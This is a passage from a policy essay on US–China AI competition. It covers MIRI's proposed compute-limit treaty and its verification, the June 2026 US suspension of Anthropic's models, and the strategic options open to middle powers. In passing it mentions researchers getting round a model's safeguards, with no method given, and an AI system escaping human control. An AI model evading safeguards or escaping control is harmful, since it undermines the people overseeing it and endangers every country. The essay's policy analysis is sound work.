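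In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Talks in Geneva that May had gone badly, partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings. Brookings thinks the new dialogue also needs to settle how it will deal with open models, China's access to American models, and chip controls.

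The 2026 agreements could reduce misunderstandings, which is worthwhile when both countries have reason to fear sabotage. None of them provides for inspections or limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

### What a binding limit would count

Amodei leaves coordination with China to the third step of his plan. Even if both states would prefer to stop advancing AI, each needs evidence that the other has stopped. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for providing that evidence. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. People could keep using existing AI.

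The draft counts the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *P* × *T* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model learns from. Training runs of more than 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and those of more than 10²⁴ would be illegal. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the upper limit after about 2.4 trillion tokens. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing as the upper limit allows.

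Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, the limits correspond to these training times:

| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval needed above this | 2 weeks | 3 minutes |
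| 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned above this | 4 years | Under 6 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned | About 2,000 years | 4 months |

A small unmonitored group of chips would be of little use for illegal training, but a hundred such groups, costing about $50 million, could reach the upper limit in two weeks if they worked together perfectly. Real connections between the groups would slow them down, but a government could afford many more than a hundred.

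Training compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would match one of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Distillation from larger existing models could add to the problem. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues compare this ban with existing restrictions on research into nuclear and chemical weapons.

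### How each side would check

Verification would start with finding the chips. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few companies can make them. China's drive to build its own chip industry could make this harder by adding producers whose output foreign inspectors don't know.

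Inspectors would next have to learn what the chips are doing. At first, they would have continuing physical access to data centres. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, so inspectors could visit less often. The two can be hard to tell apart because in reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many answers and learns from the good ones, and much of that work looks like ordinary use.

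The paper says its proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warns that new capabilities or methods could weaken it. For example, AI already does a growing share of AI research, so a lab that obeyed the limit on training could still use its existing models to find better algorithms. Inspectors would then have to check the models' work as well as the chips. Banned research might also need only a small team and a modest number of chips, which would make it much harder to find than a giant training run.

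The draft supports independent checking by both powers, so neither would have to rely on a neutral agency to detect cheating. That suits two countries that distrust each other, but it also lets each see inside the other's data centres. A government might use an inspection to steal trade secrets or find weaknesses to exploit in a later attack.

### What happens on a breach

An agreement must leave enough time to respond between the discovery of cheating and the point at which the cheater benefits. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A ban on AI training would leave the chips in place, so the warning time could be much shorter. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could pass MIRI's upper limit the same day and complete a training run 500 times larger than that in about four months.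 Other countries would have to respond within that time, unless they could disable the chips remotely or had already dismantled some of them.

Small or disputed breaches would call for questions and inspections before any punishment. A serious breach by the United States or China would be harder to handle, because no outside authority could force either to comply. In MIRI's draft, the two countries are the first members of the agreement's governing Executive Council. If the council could act only with both countries' consent, the accused country could block a decision against itself. The other country could then impose sanctions, resume its own AI development or sabotage the accused country's project.

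An agreement wouldn't remove the threats behind MAIM, but it could make them less likely to cause an accidental war. A written limit would define a breach, and inspectors could identify an honest mistake before either side attacked. The danger would be greatest if one government believed it had proof of cheating and the other insisted that its data centre was serving customers.

### The costs MIRI concedes

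Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and give up the American technological lead. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course would. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable and believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or that ordinary safety work will deal with it, could reasonably conclude that the agreement isn't worth decades without more capable AI.

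A limit on training would remove only part of the American lead. It would stop the United States from building better models than China's, but if the United States still had five times as many chips, it could run five times as many copies of a similar model. That might make the agreement easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing, which could ask for an end to chip controls in return. Trump's preference for keeping the lead and Xi's complaints about technological barriers suggest that negotiation would be difficult.

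Researchers at MIRI admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose reaching it in stages. They warn that waiting would make verification harder as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both powers might last a couple of years before a developer in another country caught up, so they want the agreement to cover everyone.

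## What each outcome would mean for other countries

A pause by the United States and China would last only until a third country caught up, so they would need other governments to cooperate. What those governments want depends on how they expect to fare if the race continues. American allies such as France and Japan, non-aligned middle powers such as India and Brazil, and poor countries with little computing power stand to lose different things. The best evidence on access to the strongest models comes from June 2026, when the US government cut off all foreign users from two of them.

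### The June 2026 cut-off

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its model for finding security flaws, to about 50 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that the company would add about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times. Thirteen are rich, the other is India, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

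Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version for the public. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But if the safeguards had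 failed, Americans could have misused the models too, so it was odd to restrict access by nationality. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that Washington may have wanted to block Fable for everyone and used export controls as the most readily available tool.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds:

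- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds could be challenged. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. It had also never used the rule about military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Canada, France and Japan had lost access under a rule written for adversaries, whatever a court decides.

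On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them".

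| Model | From 12 June | From 26 June | End of the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody | Nobody | Worldwide return on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody | Selected US organisations | 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | About 20 approved partners | Public launch on 9 July |

The Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose them. Foreign governments were not parties to the agreement, so they have no promise that the controls won't return.

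### How other governments reacted

The European Commission warned on 15 June that US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown of Anthropic's models to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Whitford, Patel and Newman found the same worry in India about foreign suppliers (2026, *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*).

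The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that the US government recognised the danger of frontier models, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The leaders discussed a scheme to let trusted countries or companies bypass the restrictions.

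Macron made a partly commercial case, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Allies also argued for access using the framing of a race with China, which had helped to justify the cut-off. Sources quoted by The National (2026) said that the United States should share its technology with trusted partners if it did not want China to catch up.

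Nobody outside the administration can say whether these arguments persuaded it. AI Frontiers had expected the controls to end anyway, because American labs could hardly develop new models without their foreign staff. The promised status of trusted partner did not become much clearer either. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described continuing uncertainty over who could join.

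### What exclusion costs

The cut-off did little immediate economic harm. AI Frontiers pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable and still on sale, that open models were only months behind, and that most work in the European economy did not need the best model available. European public services had also not yet built much around American AI, so the cut-off could disrupt little of their work.

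*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives. When the premium is small, a country that loses access to the best model can use the next one. If the best model could run research laboratories or design weapons and cheaper models could not, losing access would be far more serious. The mild effects in June are therefore a poor guide to a world with transformative AI.

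Cyber security already shows how the harm from lacking access could grow. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months of June, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If so, organisations that got Mythos in April would have had eight to 14 months to find and repair their own flaws, and those that joined in June would have had six to 12. A hospital system that never got access would face the same attackers without that preparation. Europe can't keep such models away from attackers by declining to use them, although AI Frontiers reports that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, thinks Europe should be glad to do without models this risky.

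### Three outcomes compared

The entries below are judgements about what each outcome would probably mean for countries other than the US and China if people keep control of AI.

| | US-led unipolar | Chinese-led unipolar | Bipolar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Washington decides, and allies probably come first | Beijing decides, and open releases may end | Two suppliers, each with reasons to restrict |
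| Security | Allies keep a protector that nobody can check | US allies lose their protector | Neither power can dictate, but proxy conflicts are likelier |
| Economic gains | Depend on American prices and generosity | Depend on Chinese prices and generosity | Cheaper models, but the cost of two incompatible systems |
| Say over the rules | Little, beyond persuasion | Little, and less for democracies | Some, while both powers want support |

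The stronger the United States became, the less it would need its allies, even though they would seem to have the most to gain from American dominance, since they share a defence system and, in most cases, a form of government with it. During the Cold War, Washington had to keep Western Europe and Japan on its side against the Soviet Union. It would have no such need if no rival could check it, and Macron's warning about lost customers would matter little if those customers had nowhere else to go. Winter-Levy and his co-authors expect that fast progress and a wide American lead would give Washington both the incentive and the ability to restrict its best systems, dividing the world into AI "haves and have-nots".

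There is less evidence about how China would treat other countries if it led, because no Chinese lab has been ahead. Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, but open release helps a follower win users, and a leader has less reason to do it. Z.ai already withheld the weights of GLM-5.4 at launch. In 2025 Beijing also showed that it will use a chokepoint, by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers around the world depend on. Chinese dominance would directly threaten the security of Japan, South Korea and especially Taiwan. A non-aligned country might see less difference between depending on Beijing and on Washington, unless it was a democracy that objected to Chinese censorship in the models its citizens used.

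Other countries could become richer even as their share of world output shrank. In Forethought's scenario, one country produces more than 99 percent of world output. Suppose the United States reached 99 percent after world output had grown a hundredfold. Other countries now produce about three quarters of the total, or 75 units out of 100. They would then produce 100 units out of 10,000, which would make them a third richer on average but almost powerless. Because that gain is only an average, poor countries could miss it altogether. A government that cares mainly about its people's incomes might accept this outcome, but one that cares about independence would not.

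### What two rivals offer and what they demand

A second supplier gives other countries an alternative. During the June cut-off, people outside the United States could still run any Chinese open-weight model they had downloaded. Price matters even more to poor countries. If a Chinese model does a job adequately at a fifth of the American price, a health ministry can run five times as many consultations for the same money. Two powers competing for votes in international bodies may also offer other countries training, data centres or cheap loans.

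Knowledge at Wharton draws a parallel with the Non-Aligned Movement, which grew out of a 1955 meeting of 29 newly independent nations at Bandung in Indonesia. It credits the movement with showing that 120 nations could influence world affairs through solidarity. The precedent is encouraging for diplomacy but less so for security, since Angola belonged to the movement and still became a battlefield for forces backed by the superpowers.

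Both powers also try to limit other countries' dealings with their rival. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Closer access to American technology will probably leave those eight partners less free to buy Chinese technology. The November rule on rented chips put a similar burden on countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which had not chosen a side and had no part in the dispute over what Chinese companies may rent.

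Incompatible technology would make it harder for other countries to avoid choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. Programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run on Huawei's without changes, and an agency that has built its records and security checks around one family of models has to retest everything before switching to another. A large country such as India could pay to keep both options open, but a small one would probably pick whichever supplier first offered a loan. It would then have only one supplier in practice, even in a bipolar world.

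Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told the G7 meeting that democracies should produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable. Cohere would benefit from that policy, but if it worked, US allies could get competing offers without relying on China for them.

### Who builds, tests and governs AI

In the November 2026 TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, argues that countries other than the US and China have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Vashistha had discussed the same divide in June on a Rest of World panel (2026), where Winter-Levy called AI primarily a two-horse race.

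Segal's 2025 figures support Vashistha on building. The United States had 75 percent of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, which left 10 percent for some 6.5 billion people elsewhere. Per person, the US share was about 20 times China's and about 140 times that of the rest of the world. Poor countries are probably well below the average for the rest of the world, since rich countries can better afford such clusters. People can rent computing power from abroad, so the gap in use is smaller than these shares suggest. But the country where the chips are located can stop the rental, so the shares don't exaggerate the gap in control.

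The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more influence over AI development than their share of chips suggests, because the chip supply chain runs through them. Poor countries have less to bargain with. According to a piece from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, governments without capital find it easiest to offer "your people, your minerals, and your data".

Language also limits who benefits. GZERO Media reported in 2025 that developers train most large models on a few dominant languages, such as English, Spanish and Mandarin. It quoted Juan Lavista Ferres of Microsoft, who estimated that around half the world could not use the technology because they lacked electricity, an internet connection or a model that worked in their language. The estimate is rough and comes from a company that sells AI, and use has grown since. But a cheaper model would not help someone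 without electricity, and neither a Chinese nor an American victory would by itself produce a good model in Hausa or Quechua.

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, warns that AI could drive countries' incomes apart, as the Industrial Revolution did in the nineteenth century. Around 1800, most countries were poor and incomes barely differed between regions. The comparison is imperfect, because a country can download a model far more easily than it could build a railway, and because colonial rule also held many countries back. But chips, power stations and trained engineers still spread slowly, and poor countries lack them.

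Britain is the clearest example of how Washington can limit other countries' testing of AI models. Its AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the White House wanted an American review of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the institute saw them, "because they're American companies". Washington then dropped its request that labs withhold models from the British until release, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Most countries have no comparable institute, and even Britain, a close ally with some of the world's best testers, had early access only as long as Washington did not object.

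On AI governance, an opinion article in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, points out that almost all the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 came from the global north. Kenya was the only African member. At Evian, Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some of the discussions as guests. Sam Altman told the leaders there that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". That would exclude a large part of the world's population even if every democracy had a vote.

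### Risk without a share of the lead

An AI system that escaped human control and could overpower governments would be as dangerous to Peru, which has no share of the lead in AI, as to the United States. The harm from smaller accidents would vary more between countries. A rogue system that attacked computer networks might do less harm where few services are online, though a poor country would also have fewer specialists to repair the damage.

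That changes how much risk it should accept. In the earlier formula for a state that builds superintelligence alone, winning is worth *W*, a disaster costs *D*, and building is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Suppose a disaster would cost an outsider just as much, but the outsider would get only a fraction *f* of the winner's benefit. Its limit is then

*fW*/(*fW* + *D*).

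| Share of the winner's benefit (*f*) | Limit if *D* = *W* | Limit if *D* = 9*W* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the winner itself) | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

A US government that expected to win could therefore judge a 5 percent risk acceptable, while an Indonesian government that faced the same risk but expected a tenth of the benefit could judge it five times too high. If the winner would use its power against the outsider, *f* is negative, and the outsider should oppose the project even if it is perfectly safe.

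The value of *f* is hard to know and may not be small. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so an AI that led to a cheap vaccine could be worth more to Nigeria than to the United States. Poor countries would then have reason to want powerful AI soon, but only if they would get the vaccine and if developing it required superintelligence rather than a safer, less capable system.

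Allies may also care who wins. Japan might tolerate more risk from an American project than its share of the gains would justify if the alternative were Chinese dominance. In the terms of the race models, it would share some of Washington's enmity towards China. A country with no strong preference between an American and a Chinese win has an enmity near zero, so skipping precautions to win the race only adds risk for it.

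Most other countries therefore have mixed interests in the rivalry. They gain when American and Chinese companies compete to sell existing models cheaply, but lose when the United States and China compete to build superintelligence first. The same companies are doing both, and their income from selling models abroad helps pay for the race.

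## What other countries can do

Governments outside the United States and China have to choose an AI strategy before they know how fast AI will improve or how much access to the best models will matter. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reduce this uncertainty to two variables: the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", meaning the advantage of the best systems over cheap alternatives. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

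In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies build systems that others can't copy, partly because labs learn to block distillation. As Washington restricts the best models, allied governments lobby to get their agencies access. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best option for some countries is to hold a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

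The positions of the other three worlds in the table below are inferred from their names. The advice in the first row is Carnegie's, and the advice in the other rows is inferred from the two variables.

| World | Progress | Frontier premium | What would probably help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Holding something the leader needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiating access for the tasks that need the best models |
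| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopting AI very quickly and helping displaced workers |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopting AI steadily in industries where the country is already strong |

AI seems to be progressing fast in late 2026, but for most work the best models seem to have only a small advantage over open-weight ones, the best of which were only about four months behind in the first half of the year. The advantage is larger for hacking. A government therefore needs to know which of its uses require the best models, but national AI plans often leave this question unresolved, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance.

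### Building a national model

South Korea has one of the strongest national programmes. Its government supports several competing domestic consortia, and by its count the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls this striking given the difference in resources, but does not treat the Korean models as equal to the best American and Chinese ones.

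Building its own AI model rarely frees a country from foreign suppliers. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still delay the project. France's Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers.

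The frontier premium, meaning how much more useful the best models are than those just behind them, also limits the value of building a national model. If the premium is small, a country can spend almost nothing to download a Chinese open-weight model that does much the same job. If it is large, a national model will be too weak to replace an American one. A national model is therefore most useful for languages that foreign developers neglect, for secret government work, and as a backup in case Chinese labs stop releasing their weights. Those are good reasons for a modest programme in a country that already has engineers and computing power, but a poorer country could probably get more by adapting an open model.

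### Sharing the cost of a frontier model

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, proposes that several countries build a frontier model together. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that this would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them, which would need five to six gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy about half of the AI companies in the member countries.

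Rich democracies could jointly afford the shared project. Five American technology companies may together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, though much of that is to serve customers, which the shared project would not need to do at first. But Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, told Tom Reed in a June interview that probably no treasury would happily pay its share. The project has no clear customers, and the United States could stop it. Leicht also expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion, which would put the price at about $600 billion by December.

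The United States could refuse to sell the chips, or withhold the American coding agents that researchers would need until they had built their own. It could also impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence about Ukraine. Leicht doubts that a government which considered Fable too dangerous for the open market would export the chips for a European version.

Washington could also persuade members to leave, for example by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and that Britain, Japan and South Korea probably couldn't be counted on to join because they depend on American security guarantees. Without those three, the project would have much less talent and lack its strongest links to the chip industry. Leicht proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff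 and infrastructure in advance to discourage defection.

Even if the project succeeded, it would be worth the money only if frontier models were much more valuable than the best downloadable ones and access to American models was unreliable. If downloadable models trailed the frontier by four months, the members would have spent $500 billion for a four-month lead. Leicht presents the plan partly to show why it might never work. In a reply in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj warns that setting the bar this high could become an argument for doing nothing.

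### A coalition for industrial AI

Brookings proposes a coalition in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each country kept control of how it used the results. The coalition would not try to match the United States or China. Brookings calls this approach "modular sovereignty". *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Siyi Liu, 2026) makes a similar case for partnerships built on complementary strengths.

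The coalition would concentrate on AI for critical systems such as hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. Buyers there may care more about who controls a system than about its price, and might refuse a Chinese product however cheap it was. Brookings does not think the coalition could compete on price in ordinary factories. China has about 2 million industrial robots in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan.

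This plan would also cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres, offering up to €10 billion in public money and aiming to raise at least €20 billion from private investors. Together these sums are about 5 percent of what the five American companies may spend this year. The first sites are not due to open until around mid-2028.

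Brookings proposes using money that governments already spend. Public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Committing 1 percent of that to the coalition's products would give it €20 billion in orders every year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against those orders and would gain data from real use. Airbus grew this way, with government support and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association but little capital and no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

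Under guaranteed orders, a hospital that must buy from the coalition may still pay more for a worse system. World Trade Organization rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, with exceptions for security. The plan makes most sense if the frontier premium is small, because the coalition could then build on open models. If the premium is large, foreign competitors using a much better American model might outperform the coalition's members anyway.

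### Holding a chokepoint

Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider control of a chokepoint in the AI supply chain valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI most threatens middle powers. The best-known chokepoint is in the Netherlands, where ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea has another, since SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

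A Dutch embargo would work slowly, because existing machines would keep running. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, chip plants add 100 this year, and the total would normally double every year, reaching 800 after three years. If ASML sold no new machines and the plants kept adding 100 units a year, the total would reach 400. Three years of embargo would therefore put the world only one year behind, or less if designers got more out of each chip. ASML could have a faster effect by withdrawing the engineers who service its machines.

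A halt in Korean memory exports would have an effect sooner, because every new AI chip needs memory. But the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, and the Korean companies would lose their best customers.

Both countries would also face retaliation. ASML's machines contain American parts, and American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. The Netherlands relies on the United States for defence through NATO, and South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance also warns that a country might be able to use a chokepoint, or threaten to use it, only once before its customers find other suppliers.

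Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies as leverage. It would rather make the mutual dependence more visible, so that Washington has its own reasons for restraint. But this works only if American officials consider that dependence before they act. In June 2026 Dutch and Korean users lost access to Fable along with everyone else, and Leicht thinks the administration had not seriously considered the effect on allies. Countries that control a chokepoint can probably use it more effectively to negotiate written terms of access in advance than to stop a sudden order.

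Countries without a chip industry can offer sites and electricity. In a Carnegie Endowment model (2026), a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and speed matters more to developers than energy prices or tax breaks. This favours countries that can approve and connect large projects quickly. In Abu Dhabi, for example, a data centre for Stargate, an American-led computing project, was already under construction in November 2025.

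Forethought suggests that other countries offer AI companies secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to their models, and that they buy shares in the companies. Neither measure would fully protect a country, because Washington could order a developer to withdraw its model from a data centre there, and shareholders couldn't overrule the order.

India has more to bargain with than most hosts, including a huge market and valuable data. Reliance has pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and Adani has pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable power. Spread evenly, the pledges total about $27 billion a year, or 4 percent of what the five American companies may spend in 2026. That could buy India a large role in running AI but would not make it a third pole. India is also Anthropic's second-largest market, so losing it would hurt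 the company, though the decision may not be Anthropic's.

### Adopting AI faster

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adopting frontier AI across their governments and economies. The Tony Blair Institute similarly expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from using it. Adoption is open to more countries than any other strategy, though it requires reliable electricity, trained workers and organisations willing to change how they work.

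How well this works depends on the speed of progress. In Leicht's example, an American company discovers a new material six months before its European rivals. If building a product from it takes 24 months, that lag matters little. If AI and automated factories cut the building time to six months, the American company could be selling its first product by the time the Europeans began building theirs, and using what it learned to improve the next one.

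Leicht also thinks faster adoption requires more flexible labour markets. He fears that a country that protects jobs might keep unemployment at 5 percent for another year or two, then see it reach 15 percent when its companies fail (the figures are illustrative). A government that made dismissals easier would also have to support people who lost their jobs, and Leicht would pay for the transition through corporate income tax.

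The main danger for other countries is depending on AI that others can cut off. Forethought argues that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more AI companies lose by cutting it off. But the country would also lose more, and the US government, rather than an AI company, imposed the cut-off in June. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, says every organisation that depends on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mistral sells that kind of independence, but the advice is sound for hospitals and power grids. A government can adopt AI quickly while requiring its most important services to be able to run on a second model.

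### Buying from both sides

Singapore has done well by dealing with both the US and China. Google, Meta and Salesforce run research centres there, as do Alibaba and Huawei. The Atlas Institute (2025) warns that other countries can't fully copy this, because Singapore is unusually rich, efficient and well placed.

Chinese open-weight models offer a cheaper way to hedge. DeepSeek released V4 under a permissive licence on 24 April 2026, weeks after Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners, and ORF Middle East describes the release as a Chinese counter-offer. A ministry could use an American model every day and keep a tested Chinese one on its own computers in case it lost access to the American one. Most of the cost is in testing the reserve model and keeping data in formats that both can use. This protects a country well when the premium is small, but the reserve might not be good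 enough if the premium is large or Chinese labs stop publishing their best models.

Governments that hedge more openly between the US and China may have to choose a side. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan, South Korea, India and the EU. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members.

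In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings points out that the draft does not name China, so its wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. A country might then have to give up Pax Silica to join the kind of coalition Brookings recommends, even if that coalition had no connection to China.

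### Pressing both powers for limits

The February 2026 summit in New Delhi, the first of its series held in the Global South, was the largest recent attempt to write common principles for AI. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China, and the total later rose to 91. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contained no concrete commitments, though it listed voluntary projects such as sharing research capacity between countries.

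*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AI companies made two voluntary promises of their own, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems more thoroughly in neglected languages and cultures. Neither promise slows the development of stronger models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people at the summit discussed loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that the official outcome omitted it.

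Some people had hoped that the India AI Impact Summit would produce a coalition of middle powers, but it did not. India did better commercially. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift in the international agenda from safety to the spread and use of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and urged countries to build on American technology.

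Other governments share responsibility with Washington for the lack of limits. According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, governments that want more control over AI worry mainly about dependence, and many see catastrophic risks as remote. After the June cut-off, they worried more about an American "kill switch" than about what the models could do.

If middle powers did want limits, using their chokepoints could slow the United States more than China. The Dutch government already keeps ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China, so a wider embargo would mainly hurt chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. That would give China time to catch up. Market rules would treat the two countries more evenly. The EU could bar any model that failed a safety test from its market, whichever country it came from, but a lab could still develop and use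 that model at home.

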